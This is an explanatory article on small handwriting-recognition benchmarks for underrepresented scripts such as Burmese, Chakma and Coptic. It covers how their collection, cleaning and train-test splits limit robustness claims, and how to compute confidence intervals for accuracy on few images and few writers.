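# Small, Narrow Benchmarks as Evidence for Robustness Claims in Computer Vision: The Case of Underrepresented Scripts

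## What a handwriting benchmark measures and what is claimed from it

A handwriting benchmark is a public set of labelled images of written characters that researchers use to compare recognition models. Suppose a university group builds a small one by asking 25 volunteers to write the 40 characters of a little-studied script four times each on a printed form. The group scans the forms, cuts out 4,000 images, sets 800 aside at random and trains a model on the other 3,200. The model classifies 760 of the 800 test images correctly, or 95%, and the group describes it as robust.

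The 95% is a count and isn't in dispute. "Robust" is a claim about images outside the 800, and how well the count supports it depends on which images the group has in mind. Some published claims rest on evidence as thin as in this invented example. *Modulus Matching and Interface Enhancement* describes a stretchable touch sensor and a model trained on 70% of 600 signals collected from six written characters. The paper credits the model with "strong robustness" after its accuracy held steady through 100 rounds of training. Whether accuracy is steady across training rounds has little to do with whether it is steady across people or devices.

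### How a classifier learns and how researchers score it

A script is a writing system, such as Latin, Devanagari or Burmese. Version 17.0 of Unicode, the standard for encoding characters, covers 172 scripts. Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues (2026) point out in *GlotOCR Bench* that research on optical character recognition (OCR), the conversion of images of text into text, has tested systems on a small cluster of these scripts. An underrepresented script is one with little public image data and little coverage in the training data of recognition models. The number of people who use a script is a poor guide to whether it is underrepresented. Singh, Prakash and Lone (2026), in *DohaScript*, describe handwritten Devanagari as severely underrepresented, although hundreds of millions of people speak languages written in the script.

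A class is one character or digit that the model must distinguish from the others. The invented example has 40 classes, so random guessing would be right about once in 40 tries.

A computer stores a small grey image as a grid of brightness values, so an image of 28 by 28 pixels is 784 numbers, usually between 0 and 255. An image classifier is a formula that turns those numbers into one score per class and picks the class with the highest score. Training adjusts numbers in the formula called weights. *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) describes the oldest well-known example, the Perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed in 1957. It had 400 light sensors in a 20 by 20 grid, multiplied each reading by a weight and added up the products. The sign of the sum determined which of two classes it chose. After each wrong answer, the machine shifted its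 weights slightly towards the right one. Present-day networks have many layers and far more weights, but they still learn from labelled examples by making small corrections to their weights.

The labelled examples used for those corrections form the training set. The test set consists of labelled images held back from training. A model with enough weights can store its training images more or less by heart, so its score on them reveals little about anything else. On the test set the weights stay fixed, and the researcher compares each answer with the label:

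accuracy = (number of correct answers) / (number of test images)

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, express the same result as the empirical error, which is the average error over the items in the test set. In the invented case it is 5%. They distinguish it from the expected error, which is the average error the model would reach on an unlimited supply of images from the same source. Most people want to know the expected error, but they have to infer it because they can measure only the empirical error.

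### Generalisation, shift and robustness

Generalisation has a narrower meaning in machine learning than in ordinary use. A model generalises if it does well on new data from the same source as its training data. Hardt and Recht stress that this does not include data from other sources. A source is called a distribution, meaning all the images that could have turned up and the probability of each. For handwriting, the distribution depends on who writes, how often each character occurs, what pen and paper people use and how the ink is turned into pixels. The textbook chapter *Generalization* makes the same restriction and adds that expecting a model to do well on a different distribution requires strong assumptions about how the two distributions are related.

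A distribution shift is a difference between the training data and the data that a model meets later. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, give a useful way of writing this down. They divide the data into domains, such as hospitals, cameras or users, and treat the training data as a mixture:

P_train = Σ q_d · P_d

Here P_d is the distribution within domain d and q_d is that domain's share of the mixture. Data seen after training come from a mixture with different shares. If the domains are writers, a writer who contributed nothing to training has a share of zero there, and Koh and colleagues call the problem of reading that person's handwriting domain generalisation. If the same groups of writers appear in training and in use but in different proportions, say mostly students in training and mostly pensioners in use, they call it subpopulation shift.

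Shifts also differ in how they arise. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes natural shifts, where the test images are unmodified, from synthetic shifts, where someone has altered existing images to test a model. New writers, a new scanner and yellowed paper are natural shifts, while noise or blur added by a program is synthetic. Synthetic shifts are popular because researchers can define them exactly, adjust their strength and apply them to any image. Natural shifts can't be generated this way, so somebody has to collect images that contain them.

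A robustness claim is a claim that a model keeps its accuracy under a stated distribution shift. Without a stated shift, the claim can't be checked. Checking it requires comparing the model's accuracy on the standard and shifted tests. In a made-up example from Taori and colleagues, one model falls from 80% on the standard test to 75% on the shifted one, and another falls from 90% to 76%. The second model reads more of the shifted images correctly, but the first is more robust in the sense that it loses less accuracy. A single figure of 95% on one test set does not provide this comparison.

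### Five claims of growing scope

The group with the 95% model could mean any of the following.

1. The model reads 95% of these 800 test images correctly.
2. It will read new images by the same 25 writers about as well.
3. It will do so for new writers within the same collection, who fill in the same form for the same scanner.
4. It will do so for a new collection, with other paper, devices and people.
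5. The approach will work as well on other scripts, or the result holds for vision models in general.

Freiesleben and Zezulka write all such inferences as M ∧ A → I, meaning that a measurement M together with assumptions A yields an inference I. All five claims use the same measurement, but each requires more assumptions than the one before, so a reader can accept the measurement and still reject any claim after the first.

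Claim 1 depends on correct labels and counting. Ten wrong labels among 800 could move the result by more than a percentage point.

Claim 2 requires the 800 images to represent others. Freiesleben and Zezulka list three conditions for this: the test images had no influence on the model, they are independent draws from one distribution, and there are enough of them. Choosing the 800 at random helps a good deal with the second condition but doesn't fully satisfy it, because each volunteer wrote the four copies of a character in one sitting with one pen. Strictly, "new images by the same writers" therefore means more writing from the same sitting. Extending the claim to what they write next month assumes that a person's handwriting stays much the same. Whether there are enough images can be judged from confidence intervals, the ranges that statisticians put around a measured figure.

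Claim 3 is about new writers, so the relevant examples are people rather than images. Each volunteer supplied 160 images, of which on average 128 went into training and 32 into the test. Almost certainly, then, every test image came from someone whose writing was also in the training set, and the 95% includes no test on an unfamiliar writer. Reaching claim 3 requires assuming that this familiarity does not improve the model's accuracy and that these 25 people resemble future writers. A writer-disjoint split, for instance with 20 writers for training and the other five for testing, would replace the first assumption with a measurement. This kind of split was already used on the first machine-learning benchmark, which Hardt and Recht trace to 1959, when Bill Highleyman and a colleague at Bell Labs scanned 1,800 letters and digits from 50 writers. Woody Bledsoe, who received a copy on punch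 cards, trained on 40 of the writers and tested on the other ten.

Testing generalisation to unseen writers, which is claim 3, requires a record of who wrote each image. *A 48-class handwritten dataset for the endangered chakma language* (Ferdeous, Kayum and colleagues, 2026) presents 37,708 character images from Bangladesh as a "robust resource" for models meant to generalise across handwriting styles. The paper states that the cropping program kept no link between images and contributors, so nobody can divide the set by writer. The images may well include varied handwriting, since 1,120 people took part, but the published files do not allow a test on held-out writers, and claim 3 has to rest on assumption. Singh and colleagues, by contrast, claim generalisation to unseen writers for a Hindi collection in which all 531 contributors copied the same six couplets.

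The step to claim 4 assumes that whatever all 4,000 images have in common does not affect the model's answers, or that the new collection shares it. The images came from one printed form, one scanner and one cropping program, and probably from people of similar age and schooling. Testing the assumption requires a second collection, because no split of the 4,000 images can reveal the effect of a factor that never varies. *Kannada-MNIST* (2019) provides one for the digits of the Kannada script of southern India. Its main images come from Bangalore, and a further test set of about 10,000 comes from Redwood City in California. Even a well-documented single collection may not cover everyone who writes the script. Ferdeous and colleagues gathered their forms mainly in two districts and warn that the handwriting of Chakma communities across the Indian border may be missing.

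Claim 5 shifts from the trained model to the network's design or training method. The trained model has 40 possible answers, all characters of one script, so it cannot read another script. The design or training method could carry over if applied afresh to other data, but this assumes that the script is typical of other scripts in what makes characters hard to tell apart. A claim about vision models in general also assumes that small, centred, isolated characters are a fair stand-in for photographs, street scenes or medical scans, and that one model is representative of many.

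A large number of test images can hide how few writers, collections or scripts they come from. The invented benchmark has 800 test images but only 25 writers, one collection and one script. It therefore provides only one example for each of claims 4 and 5, and doubling the number of images per writer would not change that.

Tests on artificially damaged images fall outside this scale. If the group blurs its 800 test images and repeats the measurement, it learns how well the model performs on blurred versions of the same writing. The blurred set adds no new writers or sheets of paper. To use the result as support for claim 4, the group must also assume that the program's blur resembles what other scanners and cameras do, and that blur is the main thing that will change.

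### Why so many datasets look like MNIST

Most researchers who build a digit benchmark for a new script follow the design of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Yann LeCun, Corinna Cortes and Christopher Burges assembled MNIST in the early 1990s from handwriting that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had collected for the Census Bureau, which wanted to process its forms by machine.

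The first NIST release took its training digits from Census employees and its test digits from high school students, whose writing was harder to read. MNIST's makers wanted the training and test data to resemble each other, so they mixed the two groups in both sets. They kept the writers separate, with 539 people writing the training digits and 535 others writing the test digits (Wagstaff, 2025, *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges*). This removed the shift between populations but still tested on new writers, so an MNIST score bears on claim 3 and was never meant to bear on claim 4.

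*Cold Case* (Yadav and Bottou, 2019), which reconstructed the lost procedure for making MNIST, quotes the original description: the makers scaled each digit to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels and centred it in a grey image of 28 by 28. The version in common use has ten classes and one shared, fixed split of 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. The makers advertised the set to people who wanted to try out methods on real data "while spending minimal efforts on preprocessing and formatting". *EMNIST* (Cohen, Afshar and colleagues, 2017) gives similar reasons for MNIST's spread, citing an easily understood task, small files and easy access. The fixed split also made results comparable, because two groups could each report one number and know that it referred to the same 10,000 images.

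Once thousands of programs could read MNIST files, copying the format became the easiest way to attract users to a new dataset. Cohen and colleagues used it for Latin letters so that existing classifiers would run on them directly. The Kannada set is intended as a "drop-in replacement", so a researcher can swap the files without changing the program. *Afro-MNIST* (2020), which contains computer-generated digits for several African scripts, even matches MNIST's 60,000 training and 10,000 test images in number. Ge'ez, the script of Ethiopia and Eritrea, has no zero, so its ten classes run from 1 to 10.

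Datasets that copy the MNIST format take on its image size, number of classes and convention of a fixed split, but the format does not ensure that different people wrote the training and test images. It also does not include the writers' identities, which were missing from the MNIST files until Yadav and Bottou traced them. Two datasets that load with the same code can therefore support quite different claims, depending on how their images were collected and divided.

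People who work on a particular script have good reasons to want their own benchmark. Burmese has over 33 million native speakers, yet Aung, Htet and colleagues found no public benchmark for its handwritten digits before building the one described in *BHDD* (2026). The Burmese zero is a closed circle and the one is a circle with a small gap. Latin digits don't include this distinction, so nobody can tell whether a model handles it without Burmese data. Existing software may not offer a starting point either. Kashmiri has about 6.8 million speakers, and none of the six widely used OCR engines considered in *From Zero to OCR* (Iqbal, Malik and Pervaiz, 2026) supports it. For Chakma, the motive is preservation, because its speakers are shifting to Bangla. Even a modest set is a real gain for a script that has next to nothing. *GHCR* (Yohoshiva and Challa, 2024) offers 133 images for each of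 44 characters of Grantha, a historical script of southern India. A set of that size lets people begin to compare methods on Grantha, which is a narrower purpose than showing that any of them is robust.

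## How datasets for underrepresented scripts are built

Building a handwriting dataset means deciding whom to ask for samples, what they will write on, how to digitize the pages, which images to keep and how to divide them. Each decision leaves out some of the variation in ordinary handwriting and so narrows the claims that a test on the images can support. The Burmese digit set BHDD is a useful example because Aung and colleagues describe their procedure in more detail than most. It contains 87,561 images, 60,000 for training and 27,561 for testing.

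### Writers and sheets

Researchers usually recruit contributors who are close at hand. Aung and colleagues collected digits from over 150 people: volunteers and interns at a computer university, pupils at a high school, and their own friends and family. Contributors ranged in age from their teens to their fifties, and most lived in Yangon. Other datasets had far fewer contributors. In *Handwriting Sanskrit Character Recognition*, Abir, Jahid and Liza (2025) obtained all their images from eight students. *Handwritten Marathi Character Dataset in Devanagari Script* describes a dataset by four contributors, who also helped prepare the files.

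A dataset with many writers may still cover a narrow range of people. For the Hindi collection DohaScript, Singh and colleagues recruited through five schools and colleges. Of the 531 contributors, 413 were between 17 and 22 years old, only 11 were over 24, and 305 came from two states, Uttar Pradesh and Bihar. A test on DohaScript is therefore evidence about unseen writers who are young and in education, and applying the result to older people requires a further assumption. The collection in *A benchmark dataset for Manipuri Meetei-Mayek handwritten character recognition* (2019) covers ages 4 to 60 in three districts of the Indian state of Manipur, but its public description does not give the number of writers.

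The sheet also shapes the writing. Each Burmese contributor filled at least ten A4 pages, one for each digit, with roughly 500 to 600 copies of the digit on each page. Someone who writes the same digit 500 times probably settles into a rhythm, and no digit has a different digit next to it, as it would in a price or a phone number. *Multi-Head Attention based interaction-aware architecture for Bangla Handwritten Character Recognition* (Raquib, Polok and colleagues, 2026) used a grid with one character in each cell. The Bengali word forms from IIIT, a research institute in Hyderabad, have a printed word beside each empty box. The 24 writers could use any pen and style as long as they stayed inside the box. Boxes make the later steps much easier, but they stop characters from touching, drifting off the line or shrinking at the edge of the page. A claim about letters people wrote or forms they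 filled in for their own purposes (claim 4, a new collection) has to assume that none of this affects the model's performance.

Splitting the work among contributors can also tie certain characters to certain batches. Raquib and colleagues collected their 78 Bangla characters in four phases and a small extension, and no phase covered all 78. The 18 compound characters, which join several consonants into one shape, all come from a single phase with 650 people. If the paper or scans from that phase looked slightly different from the rest, a model could recognise compound characters partly by those differences. Raquib and colleagues do not test for this.

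### Scanning, cutting out and cleaning

Most of the Burmese sheets reached the team as phone photographs, with varying light, angles and camera quality. Many sets have a narrower range of conditions. Prashanth and Mehta (2021), in *Handwritten Devanagari Characters*, collected numerals from 2,400 people and vowels from 1,400, but scanned the sheets with one scanner model. Some sets use images generated from recorded pen movements. For LipiTk's *Isolated Handwritten Telugu Character Dataset*, people wrote on an electronic clipboard that recorded the path of the pen, and a program later drew each path as a line of constant thickness, leaving no trace of ink, paper or pen pressure. Sun, Tu and Guyon (2022), in *OmniPrint*, point out that the characters in Omniglot, a widely used set covering 50 alphabets, were also drawn online, do not look natural and were never meant to be realistic. By contrast,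 Mondal and Jawahar compiled 91,000 handwritten pages in 13 Indian languages from 1,220 writers, with no constraints on how people used the camera.

The next step is to cut the page into single characters. Aung and colleagues wrote a phone app for this. It separates ink from paper with a brightness threshold that adapts to each part of the photo, then traces the outline of each patch of ink. A program then crops each digit and centres it in a 28-by-28-pixel frame. Contributors could change the settings and retake the photo until the digits came out clean. This step probably removes much of the variety from the phones, because photos that the app could not handle did not become test images. Cropping also removes differences in size and position.

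A system that reads real pages has to find the writing before it can classify anything, and that step often fails. Singh and colleagues ran a conventional line-finding procedure on their 531 pages, each with 12 lines of verse. It found exactly 12 lines on only 157 pages, or 30%. Accuracy measured on characters already cropped from the page does not reflect these failures.

Cleaning is the last step. A team of 20 people inspected the Burmese digits, and two engineers then checked the whole set again. Both groups removed mislabelled, illegible and duplicate images. Prashanth and Mehta discarded hidden characters and scribbles. Dataset builders rarely publish how many images they discard, but readers can sometimes estimate it. *Public Repository for Grantha Data Set* lists 150 contributors and, after obscured images and scribbles were removed, 133 images per character. If each person wrote each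 character once, about one copy in nine is missing.

Cleaning can also change the images that remain. Raquib and colleagues removed backgrounds, darkened strokes, sharpened edges, straightened tilted pages and thickened thin lines. They did this to all 50,700 images, including the test set, so the model was never tested on a faint or dirty original.

Some builders keep the uncleaned images. *BanglaWriting* (2020) includes both raw and processed crops. Singh and colleagues trained a network to sort their pages by image quality. It selected 288 pages as a clean core, and they recommend the other 243, which have blur, poor light or weak ink, for tests under difficult conditions. Publishing both sets of images lets other researchers measure how much accuracy depends on the cleaning.

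### Labels and splits

When writers fill a page with one repeated digit, or a grid with a fixed character in each cell, each character can be labeled by its page or cell. This method takes little effort, and the labels are mostly correct. But they record what the writer meant to write, and a reader may see a different character. If reviewers delete the images whose labels don't match what they see, they remove the hardest cases from the test set.

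The choice of classes can have the same effect. Pate (2022), in *Handwritten Devanagari Characters*, kept 34 letters and rejected 19 that people might confuse. This was sensible because the dataset was intended for CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to tell people from programs. But a model can score well on the dataset without being tested on the 19 confusable letters.

The split between training and test data determines whether a test measures performance on new writers. Aung and colleagues assigned about 120 contributors to training and about 30 to testing, and kept all of each person's pages on the same side. This writer-disjoint split is the strongest feature of the Burmese set because it directly tests claim 3 (new writers in the same collection).

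Raquib and colleagues instead used five-fold cross-validation, which splits the images into five parts and tests on each part after training on the other four. Accuracy stayed between 98.69% and 98.91%, and they conclude that the model is robust to different divisions of the data. They do not say whether they kept each writer's images within a single part. If they did not, all five tests included handwriting from writers seen in training, and we would expect similar scores however well the model reads handwriting from new writers. They also report 96.49% on what they call an external dataset, CHBCR, but they first trained on part of it. That result shows that the network design can learn a second dataset, but not how a model trained only on their own images would perform on CHBCR.

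Every contributor to DohaScript wrote one page, so splitting the dataset by page never puts the same writer in both the training and test sets. Singh and colleagues' claim about generalisation to unseen writers should still be interpreted with care, because they trained and tested networks to judge the sharpness and quality of a page, and report no experiment in which a model reads the text.

Datasets of historical manuscripts need to be split differently. Quattrini, Zaccagnino and colleagues (2026), in *A Text Recognition Dataset from Sahidic Coptic Ancient Manuscripts*, divided 53 pages in an extinct form of Egyptian into 33 for training, ten for choosing settings and ten for testing. One scribe wrote all the pages, so the test pages are new but can't show how well a model reads another scribe's handwriting. Yimer, Cristani and colleagues (2024), in *Learning based Ge'ez character handwritten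 recognition*, describe the Ethiopic dataset HHD-Ethiopic as having two test sets, one of 6,375 randomly chosen samples and one of 15,935 samples from 18th-century manuscripts. Results can therefore be reported separately for familiar and unfamiliar material.

Omniglot's original split goes further and puts whole alphabets in either training or testing. *The Omniglot challenge* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2019) describes a task in which a model first learns from 964 characters in 30 alphabets. The model is then given one example of a character from a new alphabet and must find a second example among 20 images. Because the test alphabets are new, the results are evidence about whether a method works on other scripts (claim 5), but only for this matching task.

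Descriptions of training and test splits sometimes contain mistakes that matter. *Handwritten Telugu Gunintam క (Ka)* (Muppalaneni and Ramesh, 2019) reports 516 samples in total but lists 463 for training and 103 for testing, which add up to 566. The 103 could be a typing error for 53, which would give the correct total, or 50 images could be in both the training and test sets, which would be data leakage.

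### What the 99.83% covers

Aung and colleagues trained three models on the Burmese digits. The best, a small convolutional network (which looks for local patterns such as strokes and corners), reached 99.83% accuracy, with 47 errors on 27,561 test images. In 24 of those errors, the network confused the two circle-shaped digits, zero and one. All runs used the same random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made in training, and the paper gives no confidence interval. Readers therefore can't tell how much the result would change with another seed or a different group of 30 writers.

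The test classes are also very uneven, ranging from 6,856 images of zero to 389 of nine. Zeros account for a quarter of the accuracy figure, and a model that misread every nine could still score above 98%. The paper attributes the counts to how often each digit appeared on the collected sheets. This is puzzling because each contributor filled at least one page per digit with a similar number of copies. Photographing and cleaning may have removed more images of some digits than of others.

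About 2,500 sheets with 500 to 600 digits each come to between 1.25 and 1.5 million written digits, and the published images are only 6% or 7% of that total. Part of the loss comes from trimming the training set to exactly 6,000 images per digit, and part from photos that yielded few usable digits when the app processed them. The paper does not break the figure down, so the share of digits lost because they were hard to read is unknown.

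That share matters for any claim about real documents. Suppose a fraction c of the digits in an archive would pass the same selection as the Burmese images. The accuracy on all of them is then

A = c · a_kept + (1 − c) · a_removed

where a_kept is the accuracy on digits that pass and a_removed the accuracy on those that don't. Take c = 0.9 and let the model read half of the difficult digits correctly, both invented figures. With a_kept at 99.83%, the overall accuracy is 94.8%. Almost all the errors come from digits of the kind that the benchmark leaves out, and improving the benchmark score from 99.83% to 100% would barely change the total. Even this calculation is generous, since it assumes that the archive's clean digits resemble the benchmark's.

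Cleaning a test set is still worthwhile, because wrong labels cause correct answers to be marked as errors, and nobody can score a model on a digit that no reader can identify. Cleaning makes the count on the test images (claim 1) more trustworthy. However, the 99.83% then applies to legible digits that a program has already isolated, and anyone who wants to extend it to whole documents needs to know how much was discarded.

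### Eight datasets side by side

The figures in the table come from each dataset's own paper or public description, except for Omniglot's class and image counts, which Roman and Meyer (2026) also use in *Contrastive-to-Self-Supervised*. "Not stated" means the source gives no figure.

| Dataset | Classes | Images per class | Writers | Split | Uncertainty of recognition accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
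| Omniglot, Lake and colleagues | 1,623 | 20 | 20 per character | By alphabet | No interval |
| Sanskrit, Abir and colleagues | 44 | 50–80 | 8 | Not stated | No accuracy given |
| Meetei Mayek, *A benchmark dataset for Manipuri Meetei-Mayek handwritten character recognition* | Not stated | Not stated; over 5,000 in all | Not stated | Not stated | No accuracy given |
| Grantha, *Public Repository for Grantha Data Set* | 44 | 133 | 150 | Not stated | No accuracy given |
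| Burmese digits, Aung and colleagues | 10 | 6,000 in training; 389–6,856 in test | Over 150 | Writer-disjoint | No interval; one seed |
| Bangla, Raquib and colleagues | 78 | About 650 | 1,700 | Five folds; separation of writers not stated | Range over folds; no interval |
| Hindi couplets, Singh and colleagues | 55 distinct characters | 531 copies of one text | 531 | By page, hence writer-disjoint | No recognition result |
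| Sahidic Coptic, Quattrini and colleagues | 99 | Uneven; about 36,900 characters in 3,240 lines | 1 | By page | No interval |

Only the Burmese set has a reported recognition accuracy on writers explicitly kept out of training, and no row has a confidence interval for recognition accuracy. Some of the stated figures are also doubtful. The stated total for the Bangla collection is 1,700 participants, but the counts for its phases add up to 1,950, so either some people took part more than once or the total is wrong. Quattrini and colleagues assign 15 leaves to one library and 12 to the other, then reverse the two numbers a page later.

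Roman and Meyer count 15 of Omniglot's 50 alphabets as fictional or modern inventions, including an alien script from the television series *Futurama*. The dataset is still broad, but its class count overstates its coverage of scripts that people need to digitise.

### Few images, few writers, few settings

A dataset can be small in three ways, and enlarging it in one way does little for the others.

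A test set with few images makes the measured accuracy imprecise, especially for rare characters. The ten Coptic test pages contain 68 of the 99 graphemes, the smallest units the model has to output, so the test does not measure accuracy on the other 31.

A dataset with few writers provides weaker evidence about performance on new writers, even if it contains many images. *A comprehensive Persian offline handwritten database for investigating the effects of heritability* (2025) describes a set of 21,280 digits from 2,128 people, each of whom wrote every digit once. The Burmese set has four times as many images from about a fourteenth as many people. For claims about new writers, the Persian set has the larger effective sample size, because a person's hundredth zero adds much less information than a first zero from someone else. That effective size may be somewhat below 2,128, since the contributors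 belong to 210 families and relatives may write alike.

A dataset collected in only a few settings supports claims only about the paper, devices and clean-up its builders used. The Bangla set has many writers, but they all used the same kind of grid sheet, so a thousand more writers on that sheet would provide no evidence about performance on old letters. The Coptic set has one scribe but two imaging settings, since one library's leaves were professionally scanned and the other's were photographed in uncontrolled light. It can therefore show the effect of a change in imaging, but not of a change in handwriting. *ATHAAR* (2026) covers different scribes, with 15 manuscripts of one medieval Arabic work, the Qānūn, from the 11th to the 19th century. Thirteen of them contain nearly the same chapter, so differences between them come mostly from the handwriting rather than the words.

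Dataset builders tend to think about images and writers first. *iiit indic hw words*, on word images in Indian scripts, lists many writers, an extensive vocabulary and a huge number of samples as the requirements for a good dataset, but not variety in paper, scanners or places. Kannada-MNIST is an exception among the digit sets because it includes a second collection from California.

### Why the sets stay small

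Dataset builders cannot recruit native writers for some scripts. Sahidic Coptic, for example, has no living speakers. Quattrini and colleagues used a manuscript of which only 49 leaves, held in several libraries, are known to survive, and a specialist had to transcribe every line.

Other scripts have plenty of writers but a great many characters. *Offline Handwritten Telugu Characters* (Negi and Rao, 2019) covers 937 characters, a number this large because Telugu consonants combine with vowels and with each other into separate shapes. One full set takes 11 sheets. The 83 writers filled 913 sheets, giving about 83 copies of each character. Matching the Burmese set's 6,000 training images per class at that rate would have taken 6,000 people and 66,000 sheets.

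Lake and colleagues deliberately kept Omniglot small because they wanted to study how people and machines learn a character from a single example, and 20 images per character are enough for that. The small number of images is a weakness only when someone uses the dataset to support a claim about reading documents.

Singh and colleagues observe that the shortage of public Devanagari data has forced groups to rely on private collections, so nobody can compare their results fairly. Yimer and colleagues found only one earlier dataset for historical Ethiopic handwriting. Even a small public dataset lets others repeat experiments, find mistakes in the data and add to it. The Bangla collection grew this way from an initial 7,500 images by 150 students.

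This is a convincing reason to publish, whether or not the set is diverse. Abir and colleagues write that the handwriting styles in their Sanskrit set "ensure diversity and robustness", but eight students wrote all of it. A list of which student wrote each image would have added little work and would have let other researchers test this claim on students whose writing was not used in training. With only eight writers, the test would have been modest.

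## How precise an accuracy figure from few images and few writers can be

No recognition accuracy in the table above comes with a confidence interval, but readers can compute a rough one from the published counts of test images and errors. A 95% confidence interval is a range computed by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples. The simple formulas assume that the test images are independent, but forty characters written by the same person usually aren't, and allowing for this can make the interval much wider.

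The calculations here use a small invented benchmark in which 20 people each write the 40 characters of a script once. A model is trained on the images from 16 writers and tested on the 160 images from the other four, which include four of each character. It classifies 152 correctly, or 95%. Because the model was not trained on the test writers' handwriting, the result bears directly on claim 3 (new writers in the same collection).

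### From a count of errors to a standard error

Suppose the model would read a share p of such images correctly if the supply were unlimited. Score each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, so that the average score is p. A right answer lies 1 − p above this average and a wrong one lies p below it. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the average, is therefore

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

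If the images are independent, the number of correct answers k among n images follows the binomial distribution:

P(k) = [n! / (k!(n − k)!)] · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k)

The variances of independent scores add up, so k has variance np(1 − p), and the measured accuracy k/n has variance p(1 − p)/n. The square root of that is the standard error, roughly the typical distance between measured and true accuracy:

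SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The true accuracy p is unknown, so the measured accuracy is usually substituted for it. For 95% on 160 images, the standard error is 1.7 percentage points. In a normal distribution, 95% of the area lies within 1.96 standard errors of the centre, which gives an interval from 91.6% to 98.4%.

The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of test images, so halving it takes four times as many images. For a true error rate of 5%, the pattern-recognition website 37steps gives a standard error of 6.9 percentage points with ten test images, 2.2 with 100 and 0.7 with 1,000. It recommends using at least hundreds of test images, and preferably thousands.

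### Where the normal approximation fails

A normal curve is symmetric and unbounded, whereas an accuracy can't exceed 100% and changes in steps. Schomaker (1995), in *Confidence limits for a recognition rate p*, a web page on handwriting recognition, points out that with 20 samples a single mistake lowers the accuracy by five percentage points. When the measured accuracy is near 100%, the true value can also be much further below it than above it. The formula fails when every answer is right, because the estimated standard error is then zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%, however many images the test had.

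Textbooks differ on when the approximation is safe. *Small sample statistics for classification error rates II* (Martin and Hirschberg, 1995) compares several rules. A lenient one requires more than five errors and more than five correct answers. A stricter one requires n times the error rate times the accuracy to exceed 10. The invented benchmark, with eight errors, passes the lenient rule but fails the strict one, with a value of 7.6. Martin and Hirschberg preferred the strict rule because it is more accurate at the edges of the distribution, where the interval's limits lie. In their empirical tests, 12% of the data fell outside the nominal 95% limits, and 30% did when the classifier had made no errors on the test set.

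More recent simulations of tests for language models found the same weakness. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) generated tens of thousands of artificial test results with known true accuracies and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true value. The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal approximation for large samples. With 100 independent questions, the approximation's nominal 95% interval contained the true accuracy about 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions it did so less often. Bowyer and colleagues accept that the approximation works well with thousands of questions, but they decline to name a safe minimum because it depends on the case.

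### The Wilson and exact intervals

The Wilson interval keeps the normal curve but calculates the standard error from each candidate value of the true accuracy instead of from the measured one. Write p̂ for the measured accuracy and z for 1.96. A candidate p stays in the interval if

|p̂ − p| ≤ z · √(p(1 − p)/n)

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in p, and its two solutions are the limits:

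[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

If a model reads 152 of 160 characters correctly, its measured accuracy is 95%, and the 95% Wilson confidence interval runs from about 90.4% to 97.4%, extending further below the measured figure than above it. The model could therefore misread nearly one character in ten, about twice the measured error rate of one in twenty.

The exact interval, also called Clopper–Pearson, uses the binomial distribution directly. Its lower limit, 90.4%, is the true accuracy at which 152 or more correct answers would have a probability of 2.5%. Its upper limit, 97.8%, is the true accuracy at which 152 or fewer would have the same probability. The exact method produces intervals that contain the true accuracy at least 95% of the time, whatever that accuracy is, but they are usually somewhat wider than necessary. Bowyer and colleagues therefore recommend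 Wilson or a simple Bayesian interval, which did about as well in their tests, though the choice makes little difference with 160 images.

### Perfect scores and small classes

Researchers often want to claim that a model makes practically no errors. If the true error rate is ε, the probability of n independent images without a single error is (1 − ε)^n. The largest error rate that is still compatible with a perfect score, at the 95% level, is the one that makes this probability 5%:

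(1 − ε)^n = 0.05, so ε ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If a model makes no errors on n independent images, the 95% upper confidence limit on its error rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it works well above about 30 images. Had the model read all 160 images correctly, its error rate could still be as high as 1.9%. Supporting a claim of less than one error in a thousand takes 3,000 independent images with no mistakes.

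Each character's score is based on only four images. The invented model made eight errors, so at least 32 of the 40 characters have a perfect score. The exact interval for such a character runs from about 40% to 100%, since a model with a true accuracy of 40% would get all four images right about 2.5% of the time. A model with a true accuracy of 80% would do so 41% of the time. A list of characters that the model "reads perfectly" would therefore probably include several that it often gets wrong.

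Rare classes cause the same difficulty in much larger sets. The Burmese test set has 389 images of the digit nine. Even a perfect score on these would still be consistent with a true error rate of nearly 0.8% on nines, more than four times the 0.17% that Aung and colleagues measured over all ten digits.

Balanced accuracy, the mean of the per-class accuracies, is still imprecise when there are few images. It gives a rare class as much weight as a common one. According to *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026), an interval five points wide takes around 1,000 observations in a typical case.

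### Many images from one hand

Everything so far treats the 160 images as independent draws, but they come from four people. If one writer leaves gaps in loops that the others close, the model is likely to misread several of that person's characters, while it may make no mistakes on another writer's very regular handwriting. Four different writers could therefore produce quite a different score.

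The adjustment follows from the variance. Let each writer contribute m images, and let r be the correlation between the scores of two images by the same writer. The total score for one writer has m variances of p(1 − p), plus m(m − 1) covariances of r · p(1 − p). Together these make

m · p(1 − p) · [1 + (m − 1)r]

With independent images, the expression in square brackets would be 1. Survey statisticians call it the design effect. Dividing the number of images by it gives the effective sample size:

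n_eff = n / [1 + (m − 1)r]

If r is 0.05, the design effect with 40 images per writer is 1 + 39 × 0.05 = 2.95, so the 160 images count as about 54 independent images. The Wilson interval then widens to about 86% to 98%. For comparison, *Beyond Anatomy* (2026), on identifying autism from brain scans, gives an interval of 86.3% to 98.3% for a score of 95% on 60 people (57 correct). The 160 characters from four writers are therefore about as informative as 60 characters from 60 writers would be.

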